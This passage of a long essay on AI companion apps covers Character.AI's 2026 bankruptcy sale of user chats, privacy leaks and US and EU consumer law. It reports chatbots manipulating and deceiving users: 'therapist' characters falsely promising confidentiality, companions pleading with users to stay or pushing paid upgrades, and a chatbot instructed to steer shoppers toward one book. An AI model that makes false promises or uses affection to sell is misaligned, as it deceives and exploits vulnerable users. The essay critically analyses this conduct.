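The next experiment could use the political card in the bookshop, telling customers before they start that the assistant has instructions to get them to choose one particular book and to make the others less appealing. If sales of the sponsored book fell by half, the wording of the notice would be the main explanation. If sales barely changed, disclosure would look much less promising for shopping than for politics.

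Companies are unlikely to disclose a chatbot's instructions voluntarily. People who read the political chatbot's instructions thought worse of the campaign behind it and supported stronger penalties for organisations that use such methods. The AI label caused no such backlash, so a company that can choose between the two has good reason to use the label, even though it doesn't protect people. Disclosing intent also works only if the company reports its instructions honestly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

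### Whether it would work with a companion

Neither experiment tested a companion that people had known for months. The book buyers and British voters were dealing with an unfamiliar AI and had nothing to lose by turning against it.

An attached user might react more strongly because she would feel more betrayed. Or she might hardly react if she already distrusts the company but still trusts her companion, as many people in relationships with ChatGPT do. A card that surprises people the first time may also go unnoticed after they have seen it many times, as cookie banners do.

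An honest notice is also harder to write for a companion than for the political chatbot, which had one goal and a page of instructions. A company may have trained its characters on data about what keeps people subscribed, without ever including sales instructions. The characters' instructions could then look harmless, and the notice would have to describe the training instead.

A trial could settle much of this if a companion company agreed to it or a regulator required it. It would need many participants, because only a small minority of users pay and a few of those spend a great deal. All of them should have used the same character for at least six months. They would be randomly assigned to three groups. The first would see the usual reminder that the character is an AI. The second would also see, inside the chat, what the company had instructed or trained the character to achieve, including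 any sales targets. For the third, the company would stop selling through the character. The characters would otherwise stay the same.

The main outcome would be how much people spent over the following six months or a year on subscriptions, in-app currency and anything the character recommended. If the notice reduced spending about as much as the ban on selling did, users could protect themselves once informed, and the case for a duty of loyalty would be weaker. The researchers should also measure loneliness, in case the notice made the character less comforting.

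If spending hardly changed, users might have understood the notice and decided that the companion was worth the money, or they might have understood it but found him too hard to refuse. The choice between the book and the dollar suggests a way to tell which. At the end of the trial, the company could tell users which messages had been sales pitches and offer a full refund on whatever they had bought after them, without changing the character or their access to him. People who had been happy to pay would have little reason to feel cheated, but some would take the money anyway, so the researchers would need to make the same offer for purchases that no pitch had prompted. A much higher refund rate on the pitched purchases would show that users had paid for things they did not want.

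## What companies do with what users confide

A company can profit from a user's trust in her companion without selling her anything, because it keeps what she tells the companion. Suppose she can't sleep. If she searches for "insomnia remedies", the search company learns that someone using her browser sleeps badly. A companion would ask what was keeping her awake. If she answered that her husband had started drinking again, it would express sympathy and might ask about him the next evening.

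Search companies also collect revealing records over the years, but they have to infer much of what users tell a companion outright. The companion asks users follow-up questions, remembers the answers and responds warmly, which encourages them to confide more. Users like these features, so a company can't remove them to protect privacy without making the companion worse.

AI companion companies can accumulate very large archives of users' conversations. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* reports that people talk to Character.AI's characters for weeks or months, and that the company stores every exchange. In October 2026 the service had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it, according to a court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

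The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, told the company's bankruptcy judge in a letter that such chats may include details about family conflicts, sexual orientation, medical conditions and money worries (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *What the therapist bot heard*). The federation added that people often give these details in a "conversational, unguarded manner".

Removing names from the chats would not make them anonymous, because someone who mentions her job, her town and her husband's illness over several months may still be easy to identify. A group of state attorneys general told the court that such details can make it impossible to anonymise the data by the usual methods.

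### Personalisation, training, advertising and sale

Personalisation is the use that most clearly benefits the user. A woman who has told a companion about her husband's drinking would find it less helpful if it forgot. But the company could also use the record of what she said to infer when she is lonely, and send her a notification or an offer then.

Companies also train their models on conversations. Character.AI acknowledges in its documentation that it does this and that the data may contain personal information (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in January 2026, alleging among other things that it had "retroactively" repurposed users' data to fine-tune its model, according to a summary by the law firm FKKS.

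Deleting a chat does not necessarily remove it from a model that has been trained on it. The model can retain some of the personal information in its training data, and people can sometimes extract it. Regulators can take the drastic step of making a company destroy the model. Jones cites a 2022 case in which the Federal Trade Commission made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy data it had collected from children under 13 through its Kurbo programme, along with any models built with it.

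Character.AI told the bankruptcy court that it does not share the content of chats for advertising. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a digest of the case by the anoni.net community, notes that this statement covers only sharing. A company could still use chats it never shares to decide which advertisements to show. The digest also notes that Character.AI offered an opt-out from training only to users in Britain and the EU.

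Other policies are looser still. Rauh and colleagues found that those of Linky and Nomi, for example, allow the company to use data for "any purpose". A user who reads such a policy learns almost nothing about what will happen to what she confides, and may find out only when the company runs short of money and has to sell its assets.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). At least seven families had sued it over suicides or mental health problems that they blamed on its chatbots.

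Disney had already offered the company $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its technology. The offer excluded the app and users' conversations, but the company was also looking for buyers for everything else.

Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia gave the court a list of conditions for any sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they wanted all users to have a chance to delete their data before a sale. They also wanted to stop a buyer from using chats to train models in ways that users, or the parents of minors, had not validly agreed to.

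On 27 October the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, objected to the company's sale plans. The Trustee argued that the court could not approve any sale of customer data without first appointing a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on how a sale would affect users' privacy.

The objection contrasted the company's privacy policy with what its characters had told people. When someone asked one character whether it would share what they were saying, it answered, "Not without your explicit permission". It called itself a safe, confidential space and added, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." Another promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me".

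The second promise came from a character posing as a therapist, which two consumer groups, the Consumer Federation of America and the US PIRG Education Fund, had tested. For a January 2026 report, a researcher tested the five most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI, and all five claimed that the conversation was confidential.

The company's written policy, last updated on 1 July 2026, made no such promise about a sale. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes the policy as saying the company "may disclose certain information" in connection with a merger or a sale of its assets, including during negotiations and at closing.

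### The company's argument

Character Technologies replied that the law did not require an ombudsman because its policy permitted the transfer. It also said that it lacked the cash for a much longer process, though it would accept an ombudsman in appropriate circumstances.

American bankruptcy law partly supports this argument. It restricts the sale of personal data when the privacy policy in effect on the day of the bankruptcy filing prohibits transferring the data to unaffiliated buyers. The sale must then be consistent with the policy, or the court must hear from an ombudsman and hold a hearing before approving it. A company that promised its users confidentiality in writing can therefore face more obstacles to selling their data than one that made no such promise.

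The Trustee called the clause ambiguous because it allowed the company to "disclose" information but did not mention transferring or selling it. On a narrow reading, the company could let a possible buyer inspect its records but not keep them. The company's reading seems at least as natural, because the clause also covers the closing of a sale, when the buyer takes over the assets. But a user can't tell from the phrase "certain information" whether her conversations are included.

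Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that the attorneys general, to support their case, also quote the policy as telling users that "we do not sell personal information". Lawyers might reconcile this with the bankruptcy sale, since California's privacy law, for example, does not count the transfer of data to a company's new owner as a sale, but an ordinary reader would be unlikely to guess that.

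The Trustee also asked about the timing, since the company had updated its policy while looking for a buyer. The anoni.net community found a clause with similar wording in a version from August 2025, which makes the timing less suspicious. Users may not have noticed the earlier clause, though, and the Trustee asked the company to document how it had told them about changes.

### From the ombudsman to the auction

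The states joined the Trustee's objection on 29 October. At a hearing the next day, Judge Brendan Shannon strongly encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. On 4 November he approved the auction rules, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

The court then ordered the appointment of an ombudsman after all. According to *Keeping Kids Safe*, a release from Oregon's Department of Justice (Nguyen, 2026), the ombudsman would review any proposed sale involving accounts, chats or AI-related assets. The Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. She has to report to the court before any sale, but the judge decides whether to follow her advice.

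By then the company had an opening bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which it named on 14 November. The bidder, formed the day before, offered $10 million and agreed to take on some liabilities in exchange for the app, the brand, the AI models and users' chats. The company tried to keep the bidder's backers secret. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge let the bid stand on condition that the company name them, and that it identified the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

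The contract for this opening bid gave users little protection. It required a court order approving the transfer of chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The seller made promises to the buyer about users' consent and age checks, but those promises expired at closing. The buyer made no commitment about privacy after closing, and the contract required that the court's order impose no duties on the buyer without its agreement.

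Forty-two attorneys general objected to Character.AI's asset sale. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The states asked the judge to exclude some categories of sensitive data and the models trained on them.

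Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December, but had to raise its offer to more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said the chats would move with the platform so that existing users could keep their characters and histories, and that it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18.

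These assurances answer some of the objections. A user who loves her companion would probably rather see him move to a new owner than disappear. But the states say that Character.AI had no adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025, so it probably recorded many children as adults. If the company excluded only the accounts it knows belong to minors, the sale would still include those children's chats.

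Continuity is also a weak reason to transfer the chats of people who have left. The service has about 12 million monthly users worldwide, but by the states' count, Americans had created 21.6 million accounts by March 2025. Even if every current user were American and had only one account, more than nine million of those accounts would be inactive. Some of their owners may have since deleted them, and others may come back, but the rest gain nothing from a new company holding their conversations.

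As of 5 December 2026, the judge had not ruled on the sale. He was due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete the sale around the end of the month.

The judge has a recent precedent in the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe. States asked for each customer's express consent before any sale of genetic data, which the company called impractical with 13 million customers. According to an American Bankruptcy Institute article, the court approved a sale to a buyer controlled by 23andMe's founder, and several states agreed not to oppose it in exchange for safeguards that included a permanent right to delete genetic data.

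Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), is quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly* describing bankruptcy as "kind of" a way to escape all privacy obligations free of charge. The 23andMe settlement and the appointment of an ombudsman in the Character.AI case suggest that this is too strong, but in both cases users depended on officials to negotiate protections for them after the company had failed.

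### What the price says about the data

The opening bid was less than 50 cents per American account, which made the conversations look cheap, but the figure depends on which bid and which users we count.

| Offer | Per American account created by March 2025 (21.6 million) | Per current monthly user worldwide (12 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening bid, $10 million | $0.46 | $0.83 |
| Cash in the winning bid, $24.7 million | $1.14 | $2.06 |
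| Whole winning bid, just over $32 million | $1.48 | $2.67 |

For each of these figures, the buyer would get a working app, a well-known brand and the AI models as well as users' chats, so the chats might account for most of the price or almost none of it. Disney offered $20 million for a licence without any chats, which suggests that the technology has considerable value by itself. But that licence isn't exclusive, and the deal also includes some of the company's legal claims.

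The chats could be worth more to a buyer than the whole package sold for, because the package includes burdens that reduce what anyone would pay for it. The buyer would take on liabilities and a business that loses money so fast that the cash in the winning bid would cover only about three months of losses. The company also had to sell quickly, with dozens of attorneys general objecting.

Buyers sometimes want personal data without the business that collected it. Smalley reports that Google offered the defunct Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data to use in training models. An offer to buy only Character.AI's chats would show much more about their value than the auction did.

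Even that price would not measure what users could lose. A woman's account of her husband's drinking may be worth a fraction of a cent to a company training a model, but she might pay hundreds of dollars to keep it from her neighbours. A low price could make things worse for her, because more buyers could afford the archive.

### Italy's fine and a leak

European regulators can ask whether a company was entitled to its users' data without waiting for it to go bankrupt. In April 2025 Italy's data protection authority, which had issued the 2023 order against Replika, fined the app's maker, Luka, €5 million.

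The authority found that, at the time of that order, Luka had not identified a legal basis for the ways it used people's data. It also found the privacy policy inadequate. Luka said it excluded minors, but it had no system for checking ages, and the authority considered the checks Luka added later deficient too. The authority opened a separate investigation into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika.

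The grounds of the fine matter more to the dispute over consent than its size does. Under European law, a company needs a legal basis for each purpose for which it uses personal data, and consent is only one of several. Mentioning a use in a policy does not provide that basis. Under the American bankruptcy rule, whether a company can transfer the data depends mainly on whether its policy prohibited the transfer, so silence or vague wording can help the company.

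A company can also accidentally expose what users confide. In October 2025 the security news site Cybernews reported that the Hong Kong developer of two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left a server open to anyone who found its address. The server held over 600,000 pictures and videos and more than 43 million messages from more than 400,000 users, or about a hundred messages per user.

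The exposed data did not include names or email addresses, but it included IP addresses and device identifiers, which someone could match with records from other leaks. The developer closed the server after the researchers reported it. These users would have been safer if the company had deleted old conversations or stored them where only the user could read them, but a promise never to sell the chats would not have helped.

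### What users know and fear

For *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Ma and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had romantic relationships with AI partners. Some feared that other people would see their conversations, and some tried to stay anonymous.

But people tended to relax their limits as the relationship became more intimate. They also felt that their AI partners actively helped decide what to share, and the partners sometimes encouraged them to reveal personal details. The interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that users keep making decisions about privacy after they sign up. A new user may accept the privacy policy expecting to chat about films, then start to talk about her marriage months later, when she is thinking about her companion and has probably forgotten the policy.

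Users who fear exposure may also overlook the more likely uses of their messages. A woman who gives a false name so that her colleagues don't find out about her AI boyfriend has protected herself fairly well against gossip, but the false name doesn't stop the company from training a model on her messages or using them to choose advertisements.

### Whether agreeing to the policy counts

Character.AI could argue that it speaks to users through its policy and that its characters are fiction. It displays a reminder that what characters say is made up. A user who asks a vampire character to keep a secret is presumably not asking how the company stores data. Users can also coax a chatbot into promising almost anything, and a company could hardly operate if every promise its chatbot invented overrode its written terms.

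This defence works for the vampire but much less well for the therapist. A person who asks a "therapist" whether it will share what she says may well want a true answer, because she is deciding whether to confide. Suppose a patient signs a form that allows a clinic to sell its records, then asks the receptionist whether anyone else will see her file. If the receptionist says "never", few people would think the patient's signature made that answer acceptable. The character's answer is also more prominent than the reminder that the character is fictional, because the answer responds to the user's exact question.

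The company can't check everything that millions of characters say, but it could have prevented the false promises. Users will predictably ask whether a conversation is private, and it could have made every character answer accurately or link to the policy. By January 2026 at the latest, published tests had shown that its therapist characters were promising confidentiality. A company that leaves such promises in place benefits from the disclosures they encourage, so it has little basis for arguing that users should have known better. The law may or may not treat this as deception.

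However, the characters' promises undermine the consent only of users who received one and relied on it, which limits their use as an argument against the sale. Nobody outside the company knows how many users did. A user whose character never discussed privacy can't complain that it misled her about it.

Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that people agree to a privacy policy long before anyone considers a sale, and that this agreement should not be the only protection for their most private conversations. She thinks companies should at least need customers to opt in before selling their data.

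An opt-in would be more practical for a companion app than 23andMe claimed it was for genetic tests. Most people take a genetic test once, but a companion's active users come back often, and the app could ask them the next time they opened it. The company could delete the chats of anyone who did not answer within a few months. The company would probably sell for less, leaving less money for its creditors, who could include people with claims over harm from its chatbots. That loss matters, but it doesn't follow that users should give up their privacy to prevent it.

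Users attached to a companion would still face a hard choice. A companion's memory of the relationship is largely the chat history, so a user who refused to let a new owner have it could lose the companion she knows. If she agreed, it might be only because she couldn't bear that loss. A fairer offer would let her keep the companion and still refuse to let the buyer use their past conversations for training or advertising.

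## Whether consumer law covers the problem

Character.AI's users had to rely on officials to object for them after the company had failed, but consumer law can protect people earlier, while a company is still advertising to them and taking their money. The main American rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC has used it against encyclopedia sellers, fake news sites and dating services, but a product that tells customers it loves them fits less easily into the old categories.

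### The tests for deception and unfairness

Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (1983), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead someone acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what people choose or how they use the product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that any customer was misled. In that respect, its test is easier to meet than the usual philosophical definition of deception, which requires intent.

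When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. One of its examples is a supposed cure marketed to terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggeration. By the same reasoning, an advertisement aimed at lonely people should not mislead an ordinary lonely person. A company is also liable if reasonable people could understand its claim in two ways and one of them is false. But it isn't liable for every odd misunderstanding, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

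Unfairness covers harmful practices even if they mislead no one. The FTC's statement on unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress later put the same conditions into Section 5(n) of the FTC Act, which *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) examines. A small harm to many people can count as substantial, but emotional harm alone ordinarily does not.

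Unfairness seems the natural charge when a character pleads with a user to stay, since she may know exactly what the character is and not be misled. But a lost minute is a slight injury, and the company would say she could have avoided it by closing the app. The FTC would have a better case if the pleading cost her money, for example by persuading her to keep a subscription she no longer wanted.

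### Three sentences under the deception test

The farewell line discussed earlier, "I exist solely for you", would be difficult to challenge. The company would probably call it puffery, an exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, and the FTC generally doesn't pursue puffery. The FTC has rejected that defence when people might take the exaggeration seriously, as it did with a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle". It would still have to establish what users think the line means. If they think the program serves nobody else's interests, the line is false whenever the company has tuned the character to keep them subscribed, but it may not be a factual claim if they read it as dialogue in a romance.

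This meaning is implied, so the FTC would probably need a survey of users. It would also need evidence that the line affects what they do. Users of companion apps who imagined that their companion was in love with more than 600 other people expected to mourn it, which suggests that exclusivity matters to them. But nobody in that study had to decide whether to keep paying.

A promise of confidentiality is much easier to test. The Character.AI character's assurance that it would share nothing without the user's permission is an express claim, which the FTC presumes to be material. Investigators could compare it with a privacy policy that allowed some disclosures without that permission. Under the 1983 statement, fine print and routine disclaimers may not correct a misleading message. A reminder that characters are fictional might therefore give little protection to a company whose "therapist"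 had just promised secrecy.

The FTC already brings cases about broken privacy promises. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* describes one in which the dating service OkCupid had made promises about sharing data with outsiders, and an AI company received the data. Almost two dozen consumer and digital rights groups have asked the agency to act on chatbots too. 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* reports that their complaint named Character.AI and Meta. *Coalition alleges that AI therapy chatbots are practicing medicine without a license* reports that the complaint quoted a chatbot as saying, "of course everything you say to me is confidential".

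The company's best defence would be that it never made the promise, since no employee wrote the sentence and, on Character.AI, a user may have written the character. But the company's own model composed the reply, so the reply is hard to treat as a message from another customer.

Suppose a subscription screen says that paying makes the companion "more emotionally aware". The company chose those words and put them where customers decide whether to pay, so it could hardly deny making the claim or argue that it was unimportant. The dispute would be about what "emotionally aware" means. If free and paid users get the same model with the same instructions, the claim is false. If the paid model detects sadness in messages more often, the claim may be true. If the phrase implies that the character has feelings, the company has no good evidence for it.

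The FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them, so it could ask for the company's tests. It took this approach with Workado, which had exaggerated the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text, and ordered Workado to stop making unsupported claims.

Of the three sentences, the promise of confidentiality would probably be the easiest to prove deceptive, because its meaning is plain and the company's policy contradicts it. The upgrade claim would be easier to prove deceptive only if a court decided that the company was not responsible for what its characters say.

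### Dating sites and invented admirers

The FTC has brought several cases against companies that used false romantic interest to sell memberships. In 2019 it sued Match Group, the owner of Match.com. People with free accounts had to subscribe to answer messages, and when someone contacted them, Match emailed them lines such as "You caught his eye" and "Could he be the one?"

The FTC alleged that millions of these contacts came from accounts that Match had flagged as probable frauds. Match blocked messages from these accounts to subscribers but still used the messages to advertise to nonsubscribers. Between June 2016 and May 2018, by Match's own count, customers bought 499,691 subscriptions within 24 hours of receiving an advertisement about a fraudulent message. Some of them might have subscribed anyway, but the advertisements may have brought in a lot of money.

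The FTC nevertheless lost this part of the case. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for content that someone else provides. In March 2022 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the harmful material was the scammer's message rather than Match's automatic email about it, according to Advertising Law Updates' *Court Says Section 230 Immunity Bars Certain FTC False Advertising Claims*. The court docket on PacerMonitor shows that he permanently dismissed those claims.

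Match settled the rest of the case in August 2025 for $14 million. Millar, a lawyer who summarised the case, reports that the company also had to simplify cancellation, state the terms of its guarantees clearly and stop blocking customers who disputed charges. The case took six years and produced no ruling on whether the emails were deceptive.

According to Inside Privacy's *Ashley Madison Settles Data Security and Deception Charges*, the FTC alleged that staff at Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs, created fake profiles to attract users, who could not tell them from real ones. Some of the "women" who answered male customers were automated programs.

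In December 2016, the owner settled with the FTC, 13 states and the District of Columbia for a nominal $17.5 million. Fortune (2016) reported that the company paid only $1.66 million because it could not afford the rest. The settlement also covered claims over the poor security that preceded a huge leak of users' data, so we can't tell how much of the money related to the fake women.

These cases help less with companion apps than they first seem to, because the customers in them thought a real person might want to meet them. Someone who pays to see a character's blurred selfie knows the character isn't real. But Match's winning defence would not suit a companion app well, at least where the company's own character contacts the user first.

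### Disguised selling

The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) is a better precedent for hidden motives. It covers messages that mislead people about their commercial nature or source. One of its examples is a 1976 case in which encyclopedia sellers got into people's homes by posing as researchers or claiming to deliver gifts. The FTC made them show a card stating their purpose before they went in.

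The FTC calls a deceptive first approach to a customer a "misleading door opener". It can break the law even if the customer learns the truth before paying. Replika did something similar when it told Claire Boine that it missed her, offered her a selfie and then asked her to subscribe to see it. She saw the paywall before she spent anything, but the approach began as a friendly gesture. Replika's maker could answer that anyone who downloads a commercial app expects it to sell something, whereas a householder who opens the door to a disguised salesperson does not.

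The policy applies more easily to service agents. The FTC considers undisclosed paid search results deceptive because people expect a search engine to rank results impartially. A real shop that used the persuading chatbot from the book experiment without disclosing its sponsors would therefore take a serious legal risk.

A label might not always be enough. The FTC recognised in 1967 that an advertisement could copy a news article so closely that the word "advertisement" would not stop it from deceiving readers. A recommendation in a companion's affectionate voice might raise the same problem.

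### The Replika complaint and the FTC's inquiries

In January 2025 three advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Luka, Replika's maker. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) says that Luka's marketing targeted vulnerable people and that both the marketing and the app's design were deceptive. Chow (2025) reported the complaint for *Time* in *AI App Replika Accused of Deceptive Marketing*. A statement from Encode, one of the three groups, called Replika "a manipulative platform engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data".

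*AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the 67-page complaint also accused Luka of faking testimonials and using manipulative upselling. Ordinary deception law would easily cover faked testimonials. The accusation about design would be harder to establish, because the FTC would have to show how particular messages misled or harmed customers. The complaint is only a request, and Mills's August 2026 survey of legal action against companion apps mentions no resulting FTC case.

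The FTC opened a broader inquiry in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's maker but not Luka, to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It asked how they made money from engagement, whether they used or shared personal information from conversations, and how they informed users and parents about risks, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions*.

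The FTC's inquiry was a study rather than an enforcement case, and it focused on children. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC probes AI 'friendship' chatbots for risks to kids* quotes a statement in which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak mentioned reports that employees had warned companies about inadequate protection for young users. The companies' answers could still supply some of the missing evidence about design, since the FTC can demand internal documents that outside auditors never see.

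In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy that could matter more for hidden motives. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the agency as saying that AI companies are likely to deceive users if they steer outputs "toward unexpected objectives" without adequate disclaimers. A companion that someone uses for comfort, but that its maker trained to sell upgrades, seems to fit that description well.

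But the FTC (2026) presented the proposal as a response to companies that distort answers for ideological reasons, and to state laws that it thinks push them to do so. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) supports the basic idea that people should know when a system pursues aims they would not expect. He considers this sound Section 5 law, but objects that other parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's usual analysis.

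On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive conduct. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that the news reports did not say what conduct the agency was examining, so the investigation may not concern companionship or selling.

The FTC's willingness to act also depends on politics. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* describes how the Trump administration's AI plan, in July 2025, called for a review of FTC cases to make sure they did not rely on theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". Cases about false claims for a paid feature should survive such a review, but cases based on an untested theory about manipulative affection are at greater risk.

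State officials have also taken action, mostly over other issues. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's maker in May 2026 over a chatbot that posed as a licensed psychiatrist, according to Rijo. Mills reports that Texas opened an investigation in March into allegedly deceptive mental health services for children. Both cases concern false claims about what a service is, a form of deceptive commerce, but neither appears to challenge the use of affection to sell.

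### State laws on companions

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was written mainly with suicide and children in mind. If a reasonable person might take a chatbot for a human, its operator must say that it is an AI. Operators must publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. They must also take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images from these minors. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

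An earlier draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and encouragement to use the app more, but lawmakers removed that part before they passed the bill. The final law does not require a company to say what it has trained a character to achieve, and it does not stop the character from asking an adult to buy an upgrade.

New York's AI companion law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to tell users regularly that they are not talking to a human, and to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Its definition of a companion specifies features that build attachment, but the law places no extra duty on operators who use those features to sell.

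Mills describes Connecticut's SB 5 as chiefly a measure to protect minors. If that is right, it would do little for a 40-year-old whose AI companion asks her for money.

California has considered a bill that comes closer to addressing the problem. SB 300, which had cleared a state Assembly committee in August 2026 but was not yet law, included measures against manipulative engagement and emotional dependence, along with limits on sexually explicit material. China's ban on inducing emotional dependence already covers how an app keeps people using it as well as what it tells them. But such rules can hurt users when platforms respond by deleting characters, as Cheng Yu's sudden loss of a companion shows.

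### European rules

Europe's older consumer law covers more sales practices than these new American statutes do. Under Article 7 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company misleads by omission if it hides a commercial intent that isn't clear from the context, and the omission is likely to lead an average consumer to a decision she would not otherwise have made. Figueroa points out that this doesn't require any false statement about the product, so a companion could break the rule by accurately recommending a face cream without marking the recommendation as commercial.

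The same directive bans aggressive practices, which include using a position of power to pressure a customer. Authorities can consider whether the company exploited a serious misfortune or made it needlessly difficult to end a contract. The directive also bans, in all circumstances, telling a customer that the trader's job or livelihood is in danger unless she buys. A character that says it will cease to exist if the user cancels makes a very similar appeal, although a court might not treat the character as a trader with a livelihood.

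The directive can also apply before a consumer pays anything. The European Commission's 2021 guidance says that the decisions the directive protects include continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed. The directive could therefore cover a farewell that keeps a user chatting, even if she never buys anything. The authority would still have to show that the tactic was likely to change the behaviour of an average consumer, or of an average member of a vulnerable group that the company could have foreseen affecting.

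The EU's AI Act has a separate ban on manipulation, which has applied since February 2025. It covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The harm can be financial or psychological. Getting a user to chat for an extra minute would almost certainly not be harmful enough, but a scheme that drew thousands of euros out of a lonely customer might be. A related ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, though it doesn't mention loneliness by name.

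The word "purposefully" also makes the ban harder to apply to characters that plead because the model was trained on a great deal of romantic fiction. A regulator could much more easily use the ban against a company that had measured how much the pleading earned and decided to keep it.

Article 50 of the AI Act, by contrast, is only about identity. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that such a label made no useful difference to persuasion. They suggest the EU's rules on political advertising as a better model, because those rules require advertisers to name the sponsor and, when they use personal data, to explain how they choose whom to target.

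The planned Digital Fairness Act could address the gap. The European Commission consulted on it from July to October 2025, with questions about dark patterns, addictive design and subscriptions, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Even if the Commission keeps to that schedule, the European Parliament and the member states will still have to agree on a text, so the act is unlikely to protect users soon.

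### Arguments against further rules

American critics object first on grounds of free speech. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) cites two Supreme Court decisions against the FTC's proposed policy on steering. *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* gave video games full First Amendment protection, and *Moody v. NetChoice* protected platforms' choices about what to present. Techdirt argues that deciding how a chatbot should answer is a form of editing, which the government should not police. For example, it says the FTC could treat religious answers from Truthly, a chatbot with an openly Catholic outlook, as false advertising because Truthly promises the truth.

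The objection is persuasive against a rule that makes officials decide which answers are objective, but weaker against a rule about selling. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, and the FTC's policy on disguised advertising applies only to commercial speech. Officials do not need a view on religion or politics to find out whether a face cream company paid for a recommendation.

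Expressions of affection that don't directly sell anything are harder to classify. When a character pleads with a user to stay, the plea may be commercial speech, a line of fiction or both. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. The parties have since agreed to settle, so the court is unlikely to decide the question in that case.

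Critics also accuse regulators of paternalism. Techdirt cites the FTC's 1978 proposal to limit television advertisements for sugary foods on children's programmes. *The Washington Post* complained that this would turn the agency into "a great national nanny", and Congress curbed its powers. An adult who likes it when a companion asks them to stay might reasonably object to a ban on clingy characters for the same reason. Lawmakers could let users switch the behaviour on but ban it when users try to cancel a payment.

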